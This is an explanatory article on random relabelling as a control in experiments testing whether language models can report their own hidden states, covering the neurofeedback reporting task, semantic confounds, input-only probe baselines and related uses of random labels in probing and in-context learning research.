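# Random relabelling as a control in introspection experiments on language models

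## How do experiments test whether a language model can read its own hidden states?

Random relabelling is a control for experiments on introspection in large language models. In these experiments, a researcher computes labels from a model's internal activity and then asks the model to predict them. A model that predicts them well might have some access to its own workings, or it might just understand the text, since labels of this kind tend to follow what the text means. Random relabelling is meant to remove the meaning from the labels while still computing them from the model's activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) introduced it to check an experiment in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which had reported that language models can learn, from examples alone, to report their own internal activations.

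Language models readily explain how they reach their answers, but it is hard to tell when those explanations are accurate. Li and colleagues begin with two cases that researchers at Anthropic published in 2025 about its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model evaluated floor(5 × √0.64), the steps it listed matched the steps the researchers could trace inside it. When it added 36 and 59, it reached the right answer partly through a mechanism that responds to sums near 92, but its explanation left out this mechanism and described steps it had not taken. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a similar pattern in people, arguing that they often make up explanations for their own behaviour without noticing. Singh and colleagues draw on this work.

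A researcher can record every number inside a language model while it runs. The researcher can therefore ask the model a question about its own internal activity, already knowing the answer, and grade the reply.

Introspection here means the capacity to inspect one's own internal states and report on them, rather than infer them from other evidence. Privileged access is narrower and easier to test. A model has it when it can use information about its own states that a specified outside observer, such as a classifier that sees only the text, cannot get as easily. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a follow-up to the experiment by Li and colleagues, similarly says that a target is not privileged if a third party can infer it from the prompt. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning processing that represents something about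 another of the model's own states.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes this vector through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Li and colleagues give their main reporting results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

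Each layer changes a token's hidden state in two steps. First, an attention step adds a vector computed from the hidden states of that token and all the tokens before it, so no information passes from later tokens to earlier ones. Then a small neural network adds another vector, computed from that token's hidden state alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and those scores determine its output.

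The dataset that Li and colleagues use contains two sentences that Singh and colleagues quote as a pair: "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The sentences are identical up to the second "I", so their hidden states up to that point are also identical at every layer. The hidden states differ from the verb onward, even though the later words are the same, because the attention step at "cried" can use the hidden state at "hated".

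Single numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything a person could name, so researchers usually look at directions in the space of possible hidden states. A direction is a vector, w, and the dot product w·h measures how far the hidden state h extends along it. Researchers call this step a projection, and it turns a long vector into one number. For example, in a made-up model with three numbers per hidden state, a state of (2, −1, 0.5) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6.

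Researchers can choose the direction in many ways, and Li and colleagues use two. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on vectors taken from a model. Theirs is a logistic regression, which computes x = w·h + b for each hidden state h and turns x into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labels supplied by people. If the labels say whether a sentence describes something immoral, w becomes the direction along which the model's hidden states best separate the immoral sentences from the acceptable ones. A probe that works well shows that the hidden states carry this information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

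Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a collection of hidden states varies most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the components are ranked by how much of the variance they explain. The early components capture large differences among the sentences, whatever those differences are about, while a component several hundred places down the list captures very little.

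In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the language model is supposed to find out through in-context learning which direction in its own hidden states the researcher has in mind. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. For example, if a prompt contains a few dozen film reviews, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and then one more review with the number missing, a model will often fill it in correctly because it has picked up from the examples that 1 goes with praise.

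### The reporting task

The design comes from neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which an experimenter records a person's brain activity, reduces it to a single score and shows the person the score as it changes. In an example from Li and colleagues, people look at frightening pictures of spiders while a screen displays a fear score, and they try to lower the score by whatever mental means they can find, such as imagining lovely spiders. With a language model, the experimenter can put the score in the prompt as text. Li and colleagues call this the neurofeedback reporting task. Singh and colleagues call it self-report classification, which is a more neutral name and a better one, because the model only classifies.

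The sentences come from ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Li and colleagues sampled 1,200 items from its commonsense morality subset. Each item is a short first-person description of something a person did or meant to do, labelled as morally acceptable or not. The researchers used 600 items to fit the directions, with a separate logistic regression and a separate principal component analysis for each layer. They kept the other 600 for the task, so no test sentence had been used to fit the directions.

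To label a sentence, they take the hidden states of all its T tokens at one layer and average them, project the average onto the chosen direction w, which from here on is the target direction, and compare the outcome with a threshold θ:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

a = w · h̄

label = 1 if a ≥ θ, otherwise 0

Since a projection is linear, a is also the average of the individual tokens' projections. A sentence is labelled 1 if its value of a is above the median for all the sentences, so about half of the sentences receive each label, and a model that always gives the same answer will be right about half of the time. For the moral direction too, a 1 means that the sentence scores above the median on the probe's scale, which usually agrees with the dataset's human labels. Li and colleagues mostly use two labels, and they report similar results with a finer scale.

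The prompt is a long conversation. It opens with instructions that describe a classification task and define each number as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". In each of the N examples that follow, the user writes "Say something", and the assistant replies with a sentence from the dataset and its score. Li and colleagues kept the user's message neutral because a request to say something immoral, for instance, would reveal the target. The final exchange has a new sentence and a blank where the score should be. The researchers compare the model's output scores for the tokens "0" and "1" and take the token with the higher score as its answer.

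Li and colleagues took these sentences from the dataset and put them in the assistant's place, so the model did not write them. The grading does not depend on the phrase about the brain. A model that ignored the phrase and treated the task as a puzzle about which sentences get a 1 would see the same examples and be graded against the same answers. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, reuses the wording almost word for word in a test with three labels and 30 examples, ten for each label. The sentences in that test are questions with a false claim planted in them.

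Li and colleagues ran their experiments on seven models with openly available weights, because computing the labels requires access to the hidden states. Four belong to Meta's Llama 3 series, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and three to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, the largest with 7 billion. They chose versions that the makers had trained to follow instructions, partly because these may do better at the task and partly because the researchers were interested in the internal states that go with the role of an assistant. The models date from 2024, and most are small.

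### Did the model have the state it is asked about?

This procedure is ambiguous about which hidden states Li and colleagues used for the labels. A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the same sentence produces one set of hidden states when the model reads it on its own and a somewhat different set when it follows two hundred other sentences and their scores.

The paper does not state whether the hidden states were measured inside the conversation or on each sentence alone, and the evidence is mixed. The notation attaches the prompt to every hidden state, and the diagram of the method shows the activations coming from the assistant's tokens, with earlier tokens in front of them. Both suggest measurement inside the conversation. But the main text describes the activations as "elicited by that sentence", and the directions come from hidden states "across dataset sentences", with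 no mention of a conversation. The notation may be weak evidence, because it also covers a companion task in which the model has to shift its activations towards a given label. Detecting that shift requires measuring inside the conversation.

Singh and colleagues read the procedure the other way. They say the labels were derived from the model's activations and then used as targets "in a fresh run, with new inputs". When they repeated the experiment, they computed scores for a batch of 500 sentences and split the scores into two groups before building prompts of different lengths from the sentences, so each sentence kept its label wherever it appeared. They call their protocol an exact reproduction, but they fitted the directions on 900 sentences instead of 600 and split the scores by clustering instead of at the median. Their account is therefore good but not conclusive evidence about the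 original. Fixing labels in advance is also much less work. If each label depended on the conversation so far, the researcher would have to run the model to the end of one sentence, compute its label and write it into the prompt before going on to the next. On balance, the labels seem more likely to describe each sentence on its own.

If the label comes from an earlier run in which the model read the sentence by itself, the model has to report on a state it no longer holds. It keeps no trace of that run, and its current state is related but altered by the intervening text. The two states may be similar enough for the model to answer correctly. But the question is then closer to "what would go on in you if you read this sentence by itself?" than to "what is going on in you?" The answer depends only on the sentence and the model's fixed weights, so an outside observer would need to see only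 the sentence to guess the label.

The test would be different if the labels were computed from hidden states inside the conversation. The labelled state would then be present at the positions of the sentence's tokens while the model works out its answer, and the attention step could in principle retrieve it. The same sentence could get a 1 in one prompt and a 0 in another, so an observer would need the whole conversation to predict the label. Later researchers have been more explicit about where the labels come from. For example, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) computes its scores from the hidden states on the sentence's tokens "with the rest of the conversation as context".

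When a label is based on a hidden state from the last layer, the model cannot look up that state. Attention at each layer reads the output of the previous layer, and no layer follows the last one, so later tokens never read its hidden states. The model uses them only to choose the next token. At best, the model can rebuild something like the labelled state from earlier layers.

### What Li and colleagues found

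Li and colleagues report that the model's predictions improve with more examples, both in accuracy and in cross-entropy, which also reflects how much confidence the model puts on the right label. We would expect this if the model were gradually working out from the examples what the labels have in common.

The model's accuracy depends heavily on the target direction. The moral direction, which comes from logistic regression, is by far the easiest. Accuracy on it climbs quickly, then levels off above the accuracy for any principal component. Li and colleagues judge that performance on the components still "remains substantial", and it is better for early components than for late ones. Across all their experiments, they used the components at ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 as targets.

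Li and colleagues conclude from the comparison that directions are easier to report when they have a clear meaning and when they explain more of the variance. They base the first conclusion on the moral direction, which has a clear meaning and which most of the components overlap with only slightly or not at all. They base the second on the drop in accuracy from higher-ranked to lower-ranked components. They also note that accuracy for the same component varies from layer to layer in a way that its overlap with the moral direction does not explain, so other factors that they have not identified must play a part.

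The directions they chose make it difficult to separate these two factors. An early component explains a lot of variance, but it may also match a property of the sentences, other than morality, that a reader would recognise. A small overlap with the moral direction does not rule that out. The last component on the list, the 512th, is close to the end of what the data can define, because principal component analysis of 600 sentences can extract at most 599 components with any variance. A different sample of 600 sentences would probably have produced a completely different direction for this component, so it is not very surprising that a model struggles to learn it from examples.

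From the overall pattern, Li and colleagues infer that the model has a "metacognitively reportable space", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. The directions that a model can report would then span a space with far fewer dimensions than the full space of its hidden states. In the abstract of the version that appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they write that models can monitor "only a small subset of their neural activations". The models also do much worse than an ideal observer, a classifier with direct access to all the hidden states, which supports the same conclusion.

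Li and colleagues find a parallel in neuroscience encouraging. People and animals learn to control a feedback signal much more readily when it depends on patterns of activity that their neurons already produce together than when it depends on unusual ones. With hours or days of training, though, they can learn to control even a single neuron, and the connections in their brains change as they learn. In the language-model experiment, only the prompt changes. The limits that Li and colleagues describe may therefore be limits on what a model can learn from examples in its prompt, and a model with further training might get past them.

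Inferring a space of reportable directions from these accuracies is a large step. Li and colleagues tested only a handful of directions at each layer, out of a space with thousands of dimensions, and accuracy declines gradually along the ranking, with no obvious point at which a direction stops being reportable. Their only estimate of the size of such a space, somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions, comes from the companion task and not from reporting. Calling it a space is a fair summary of the trend, but treating it as a measurement of how much of its own hidden states a model can access requires the further assumption that the model answers by reading those states.

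Li and colleagues explicitly assume that accurate prediction requires the model to monitor internally the activations that define the correct label. They argue that during the task the model never sees people's moral judgements of the sentences, which exist only in the dataset. It sees labels computed from its own hidden states, and the paper describes these labels as "internally accessible" to the model. On this reasoning, a model that learns to predict the labels must have accessed those states.

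Elsewhere, the same paper is more cautious. It says that words like "thought" and "metacognition" are not meant to suggest that a model is conscious or that its mechanisms resemble a person's. It also does not claim that its method reveals any metacognitive capability beyond what ordinary in-context learning already shows. It presents precision as the method's advantage. Labels computed from a target direction specify which internal process the model needs to detect, which an ordinary set of examples leaves unclear. A researcher can then measure how well the model reports that process.

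In ordinary in-context learning, a model looks at some labelled sentences, finds a property that separates the 1s from the 0s, and applies it to the next sentence. When it does this with film reviews, nobody concludes that it has been examining its own hidden states, although every step runs through them. Li and colleagues know exactly which direction their labels came from, but that doesn't determine how the model arrives at its answer. The models did best on the moral direction, where most readers would sort the sentences into much the same two groups based on the acts they describe.

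## How could a model pass the test from the text alone?

A person who knew nothing about the inside of a language model could do well on the moral version of this test. The probe's labels mostly agree with the human ones, so anyone who notices from the examples that wrongdoing tends to be labelled 0 can apply that rule to the next sentence and usually be right. Singh and colleagues argue that the model may be doing the same thing. The correlation between the labels and the meaning of the text is a semantic confound. A model can succeed by understanding the sentences, so a good score can't show that it has read its hidden states.

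### One pair of sentences

Suppose that acceptable acts get high projections, that of the two sentences about the crying baby, the one with "loved" gets 1.4 and the one with "hated" gets −0.9, and that the median for all the sentences is 0.2. The "loved" sentence then scores 1 and the "hated" sentence scores 0. The prompt contains the "loved" sentence with its score, along with a few dozen others in which kind or harmless acts mostly have 1s and cruel or dishonest ones mostly have 0s. The last sentence in the prompt is "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and its score is missing.

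A model could answer 0 because the new sentence is a cruel thing to say to a baby. It could also infer from the examples which direction the researcher chose, retrieve its hidden states for the sentence and estimate which side of the median they fall on. The two methods give the same answer for this sentence and most of the others, and differ mainly where the probe disagrees with the people who labelled the dataset.

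It is hard to tell a model that reads its hidden states from one that only judges the text. For example, suppose the probe's labels match the human labels for 85% of the sentences, and the model's own moral judgements match the human labels for 90%. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, a model that relies only on its moral judgement will match the probe's labels for 78% of the sentences (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78). It would look fairly good at reading its own hidden states without having tried to read them.

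Even the sentences on which the probe and the annotators disagree would not show whether the model relied on the text alone, because the probe's mistakes may also depend on the wording. The probe might give a 0 to a harmless sentence about hating the taste of cough syrup because the word "hated" usually appears in sentences about worse things. A model could learn that pattern from the examples too.

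Li and colleagues acknowledge this correlation but point out that the model is never shown the human labels. The model can pass the test without them if it can make the same judgements itself, and a model trained on a huge amount of human writing can easily tell a cruel remark from a kind one. In fact, the probe can sort new sentences correctly only if the model's hidden states already differ between the moral and the immoral ones. A better probe produces labels that follow the moral judgements more closely, which makes them easier to guess from the text.

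The confound can also explain why the moral direction was the easiest. A clear meaning would help just as much if the model worked from the text alone, because readers can usually spot a property that has a name. The confound also fits the large gap between the model and a classifier trained directly on the hidden states, since a model that did not use its hidden states would also do worse than the classifier.

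### Principal components and the words in a sentence

Random relabelling provides a control for the moral version of the test by shuffling the human labels before the researcher trains the probe. It can't provide one for principal components, because principal component analysis uses no labels. Li and colleagues take the small overlap between most components and the moral direction as a sign that these components lack a clear meaning.

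Singh and colleagues suggest that a component could follow other aspects of meaning, or even superficial properties such as sentence length. Length could affect a component through averaging over tokens, for example. Suppose every sentence ends with a full stop, whose hidden state always has a value of 10 along some direction, while every other token's has a value of 0. The average is then 2 in a sentence of 5 tokens and 0.5 in a sentence of 20. If the sentences differed more along this direction than along any other, it would be the first principal component, and splitting at the median would separate the short sentences from the long ones. The model could then pass the test just by learning that short sentences are labelled 1.

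This example is invented, and Singh and colleagues do not show that any component tracks length. They test more generally whether the words of a sentence are enough to predict its label. They use an input-only baseline, which predicts the label from the text or a simple numerical version of it, without access to the model's later hidden states.

Singh and colleagues' predictor is a linear probe on layer 0. Before the first attention step, a token's hidden state is just its embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token, so "hated" has the same embedding in every sentence. The predictor uses the average of the embeddings in a sentence, which discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same average. The embeddings belong to the model, so the predictor has some access to the model's internals, but they contain nothing about how the model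 went on to process the sentence.

Singh and colleagues train the probe to predict the labels that the first principal component produces at a later layer. They train it on 100, 200, 300 or 400 sentences from a sample of 500 and test it on the rest. They repeat this for every layer and for many samples, then average the accuracy across layers and runs. The language model gets the same number of examples in its prompt. They run the comparison for the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

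For both models, the probe's accuracy stays close to the model's as the number of examples grows, and is typically as good or better. Singh and colleagues report similar results for the other components. For additional models, they describe the first component's labels as almost perfectly predictable from layer 0. An unordered collection of words is therefore enough to predict the labels about as well as the language model does from whole sentences. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had to examine its own internal states to predict them.

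Averaging across layers can hide an advantage for the model in the late layers. After one or two layers, a hidden state is still the embedding plus a couple of additions, so the probe should do well on early layers. If it beat the model there and lost to it on the late layers, the two averages could still match. Singh and colleagues also divide the projections by clustering, which, unlike a median split, doesn't make the two groups equal in size. Chance is therefore the share of the larger group, which can be above 50%.

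The same objection applies to the companion task, in which the model must shift its activations towards a given label. *In-Context Neurofeedback* points out that the original control experiments do not ensure privileged access to the target, so superficial mechanisms could explain the results. Singh and colleagues attribute the results to controlled generation, meaning that the model simply writes the kind of sentence the label stands for. This explanation is convincing where the model writes its own sentence, but less so for the version in which Li and colleagues supplied the sentence. The effects in that version were much smaller, however.

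### Belief Dominance

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use a task in which cues in the text should be harder to find. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, they plant a false answer in a factual question and measure how strongly the true and false answers each appear in the model's hidden states while it replies. Singh and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France, with Rome as the planted answer. The prompt may state that the capital is Rome without citing a source, or attribute the claim to a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia, or an unreliable one, such as an anonymous Reddit post.

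Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call the two answers competing beliefs, and they call their measure Belief Dominance. To check whether a hidden state carries "Paris", they run the model a second time on a neutral prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and replace the hidden state at the "x" with the one they want to examine. Then they let the model continue writing. If it mentions Paris, the hidden state scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise it scores 0. They try the replacement at several layers of the second run, and one mention is enough. Belief Dominance is the average of these scores:

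BD(Paris) = hidden states that score 1 for Paris / hidden states examined

For example, a 50-token reply examined at 20 layers gives 1,000 hidden states. If 300 of them produce a mention of Paris and 100 produce one of Rome, Paris has a dominance of 0.3 and Rome has 0.1.

The researchers then use k-means clustering to sort the dominance values into low, middle and high, and ask the model to predict the category of new questions. They measured dominance in an earlier run, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, using about 100 tokens on average for Llama and 70 for Gemma. In the prediction task, the model gives only a label. The relevant hidden states therefore belong to a reply it has not written this time, so at best it is predicting how it would have replied.

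Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues thought the rule was difficult to infer from the examples, given "the lack of apparent superficial linguistic patterns". Singh and colleagues tested this with two more probes on layer-0 embeddings. One receives the embeddings of the subject and the planted answer (France and Rome), and the other receives those of the true answer and the planted answer (Paris and Rome). Neither receives the rest of the prompt, so their inputs don't include who made the claim, or even that the two answers conflict. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues provided the dominance values for this reanalysis, which covers Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B.

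| Test items | Predictor | Llama, true answer | Llama, planted answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they come | Always the commonest label | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| As they come | Language model, 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| As they come | Probe on subject and planted answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| As they come | Probe on true and planted answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
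| Equal numbers of each label | Language model, 30 examples | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Equal numbers of each label | Probe on subject and planted answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers of each label | Probe on true and planted answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Picking one of the three labels at random gives an accuracy of 0.33, however common each label is, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use this figure as chance. But the labels are not equally common, so always giving the most common one would score 0.57 for the planted answer, which is better than either language model did. Singh and colleagues list the same shares of the most common label for Llama and Gemma, which is odd because each model's labels come from its own hidden states.

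The majority-class baseline is a harsh standard here because nothing in the examples revealed which label was most common among the test items. The language models saw ten examples of each label, and Singh and colleagues balanced the probes' training data in the same way. The second half of the table balances the test items as well, so any strategy that ignores the question should score about 0.33. The language models still beat that score, though Llama's score for the planted answer drops from 0.54 to 0.39. Much of its original success probably came from giving the most common label often. The probes outscore the language models in every column, although the gap for Llama on the true answer is small.

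Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes succeed because of simple facts about the entities, such as how often they appear in written text. Earlier research found that this frequency affects both how well a model recalls a fact and how easily a contrary claim in the prompt changes its answer. A reader could also guess that such a claim is less likely to change a model's answer about Paris, which it has read about many times, than its answer about an obscure radio host.

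This comparison is weaker than the one for principal components, because the probes trained on 450 items while the language models had only 30 examples. The result shows that the entities carry the information, but not that an outside observer could have learned to use it from so few examples. Singh and colleagues describe a random split of 900 items, half for training and half for testing. Those items seem to be 300 questions, each in three wordings. If the split ignored which question an item came from, about three-quarters of the test items would share both entities with at least one training item. A probe that receives only the entities could then do fairly well by memorizing pairs of entities, without learning anything about fame or frequency.

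To rule out reliance on the text, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the question unchanged and injected a hidden state that stood for the planted answer while the model was reading. They reasoned that a model relying on superficial patterns would give the same predictions as before. The share of factual questions for which the model predicted high dominance of the planted answer rose from 17% to 47% for Gemma and from 7% to 24% for Llama. In a harder task, in which the competing answers were the two things a pronoun might refer to, the effects were weaker for Gemma and absent for Llama.

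Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its prediction directly from its representations of the entities. Injecting more "Rome" would then change the prediction in the same way as a prompt that made Rome more prominent. This seems right, because a model can respond to the text only through its hidden states. Altering them should change any answer that depends on the meaning of the question, whether or not the model is monitoring itself. The experiment does rule out that the prediction depends only on the prompt's surface wording and not on how the model interprets it, but few people would expect a language model to work that way.

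### What follows when the baseline matches the model

The model's score doesn't require access to the later hidden states if a predictor without that access does as well from the same number of examples. Singh and colleagues claim that this is true of the published results, but they accept that another version of the test might require such access. The model's accuracy on the first principal component is therefore no longer evidence that it monitors its activations.

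The model's failure to beat the probe does not show that it lacks introspective access, since the two could reach similar scores by different methods. It would help to know which sentences each got wrong. If they failed on the same ones, they were probably using the same cues. If the model often succeeded where the probe failed, it would be using something the probe lacks, but this could just be a better understanding of the sentence, since the probe has no information about word order. For the same reason, beating this probe would not have proved much, and a fair test needs stronger outside observers.

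Psychologists faced a similar problem with people. Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of observers who had only heard the situation described. The two were often very similar, even when both were wrong about what had influenced the behaviour. The observers must have relied on common ideas about why people do things, and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the people explaining themselves probably had too. Singh and colleagues also cite the psychologist Asher Koriat, who showed in 1997 that people's apparent insight into their own memories comes from cues such as familiarity rather than direct access to the memories.

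Nisbett and Wilson expected people to explain their behaviour correctly when its real cause is both easy to notice and plausible, because common sense then gives the right answer. The moral labels put a language model in much the same position, since the act a sentence describes mostly determines its label.

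## How does random relabelling differ from other uses of random labels?

In random relabelling, the researcher shuffles the human labels among the sentences, trains the probe on the shuffled labels and uses the direction it finds as the target. The labels that the language model has to predict all come from one rule, the projection onto that direction. They are therefore not random themselves, and a predictor could in principle get every one right. The language models that Singh and colleagues tested scored close to what they would have got by always giving the most common label. Researchers had used random labels for other purposes long before this, and a low score means something different in each case.

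### Control tasks for probes

A probe that predicts each word's part of speech might succeed because the hidden states separate nouns from verbs. Or it might identify the word from its hidden state and memorise that word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise.

In their control task, every distinct word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often so that the frequencies resemble the real ones. A word keeps its tag wherever it appears. If "dog" happens to get the tag for past-tense verbs, it counts as a past-tense verb in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then calculate the probe's selectivity:

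selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on almost 40,000 sentences, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network is much better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about what ELMo's hidden states contain. Cutting the network's middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points, and its accuracy on the real tags was still 97.2%.

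A high score on the control task counts against the probe, whereas a high score after random relabelling would count in favour of the language model. In the control task, the word alone determines the tag, so a look-up table is enough to score well. In random relabelling, the test sentences are new and their labels depend on a projection of their hidden states, so memorising the examples in the prompt would not help.

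Hewitt and Liang contrast their method with an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave each training example its own random label to show that neural networks can fit noise. Random relabelling starts in much the same way. With 900 sentences and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including shuffled ones. But Singh and colleagues use the shuffled labels to pick a direction, not to study how well the probe fits.

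Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, and a reader needs the rest of the sentence to tell which. In a control task, it always has the same tag, so the context no longer matters. The best solution involves no learned rule. It looks up the tag that a word had in the training data and guesses the commonest tag for any new word, which gives an accuracy of:

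1 − (share of new words × share of test tags that are not the commonest)

If 4% of the test words were new and 85% of the tags were not the most common one, the look-up table would label 96.6% of the test words correctly (1 − 0.04 × 0.85). Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language also involves memorising its words.

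Most of this objection does not apply to random relabelling, because a look-up table is useless there. But an arbitrary projection is very unlike anything in ordinary text, so it isn't surprising that a language model has difficulty with it. Pimentel and colleagues also argue that hidden states contain no more information about grammar than the sentence itself. If they are right, perhaps no label computed from hidden states can be independent of the text.

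Hewitt and Liang assumed that a high score on the control task could only come from the probe, because the tags were random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on a copy whose weights they had reset to random values. They used logistic regression, a small neural network, and a method in which GPT-2 produces the tag. For the last method, they trained a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input and left the model's weights unchanged.

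Resetting the weights reduced accuracy on the random tags from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression and from 69.6% to 45.7% for the network. The prefix's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, barely better than always giving the most common tag. The tags were equally random for the trained and reset models, so accuracy must also depend on the hidden states. Training probably makes it easier to tell which word a hidden state belongs to. The prefix ranked worst of the three methods by selectivity, even though it had learned the least from the model with random weights.

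Random relabelling is similarly ambiguous, because a language model's score on an arbitrary target depends both on what it can do with its hidden states and on how well it learns arbitrary rules. GPT-2 got about three-quarters of the random tags right, but it had a trained prefix and 116,000 training examples. Singh and colleagues' main experiments put at most 499 examples in the prompt and don't train any part of the language model.

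### Permutation tests

A permutation test is a standard way to check whether a result could be due to luck. Suppose a model labels 100 sentences 0 or 1, and the correct label is 1 for 50 of them. The model answers 1 for 50 sentences and gets 62 of the 100 right. The researcher keeps the model's answers, shuffles the correct labels among the sentences, and counts the matches again. Doing this 999 times shows how well the same answers would do if they had no connection to the labels. If 14 of the shuffles produce 62 or more matches, the p-value is (14 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.015, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

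In this version, no model has to learn the shuffled labels. In another, the researcher retrains a classifier on every shuffled dataset, and the classifier should fail on new items because the labels follow no rule. After random relabelling, the labels do follow a rule, so a model that fails has missed one it could have found.

A permutation test also can't detect the semantic confound. A model that only judged how cruel each sentence was would easily pass on the moral direction, because its answers would match the labels.

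Researchers could combine the two methods by repeating the whole procedure with many shuffles. A single shuffle gives one arbitrary direction per layer, and some arbitrary directions are probably easier to learn than others. Repeating the shuffle would show how much this matters. Singh and colleagues average their results over layers and samples of sentences, which does not isolate the effect of the shuffle. If accuracy were higher for the original moral direction than for all of the shuffled ones, this would show that the human labels make the task easier, but not how the model does the task.

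### Random labels in the prompt

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, put the random labels in the prompt. They gave language models 16 labelled examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the labels with random ones. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

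Min and colleagues still graded the answers against the correct labels, so a model could do well by ignoring the random ones. They concluded that the examples help in other ways, by showing what the texts look like, which labels are possible, and how the prompt is laid out. Replacing the example texts with unrelated ones lowered the scores of most of the models they examined by 3 to 16 points, much more than randomising the labels did.

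After random relabelling, a model cannot succeed by ignoring the labels, because they are the only clue to the target. If it answered with its own moral judgements because the sentences were about right and wrong, it would score at about chance. Even in the original test, the model needs the labels to learn whether 0 or 1 stands for wrongdoing.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that such experiments can mix up. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new relationship between inputs and labels. In the paper's experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, recognition alone gave reasonable results but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples.

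A test from *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) shows the difference, using made-up sums such as "51(?)36=". The hidden rule is to add the two numbers plus one, so the answer is 88. A model given few examples tends to fall back on ordinary addition and answer 87, but with more examples it learns the extra step. Wang, Tang and colleagues found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

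For the moral direction, the model mostly has to recognise a property it already knows. If it considers 16 familiar properties of the sentences, and either group could be the one labelled 1, there are 32 possible rules. If each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, five examples are enough. The real task needs more because the probe sometimes disagrees with people, but the model is still choosing among familiar properties. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that accuracy on the moral direction rises quickly and then levels off.

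For an arbitrary direction, the model has no such shortlist. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the prompt has only a few hundred examples, so countless directions would fit every example and still give different labels to the next sentence. Even a model that could read its hidden states perfectly would need a good way of guessing which direction the researcher had chosen.

Singh and colleagues partly addressed this problem after a reviewer raised it, by running a version with more examples than there are numbers in a hidden state. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with a very long context. Accuracy on the arbitrary direction remained low, so a shortage of examples is not the whole explanation, although the model may still have been bad at learning from thousands of them. Model size made no obvious difference either, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave similar results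 to the 8-billion-parameter version. We might have expected some improvement given Pan and colleagues' findings, but those come from older models and ordinary classification tasks.

### Other targets that are supposed to have no meaning

Li and colleagues tried to avoid meaningful targets without randomising anything, by using principal components far down the ranking. Singh and colleagues present random relabelling as a way to do this without assuming that these components have no interpretation. That assumption is doubtful, because a property can be obvious to a reader but change the hidden states only slightly, which would put it far down the ranking.

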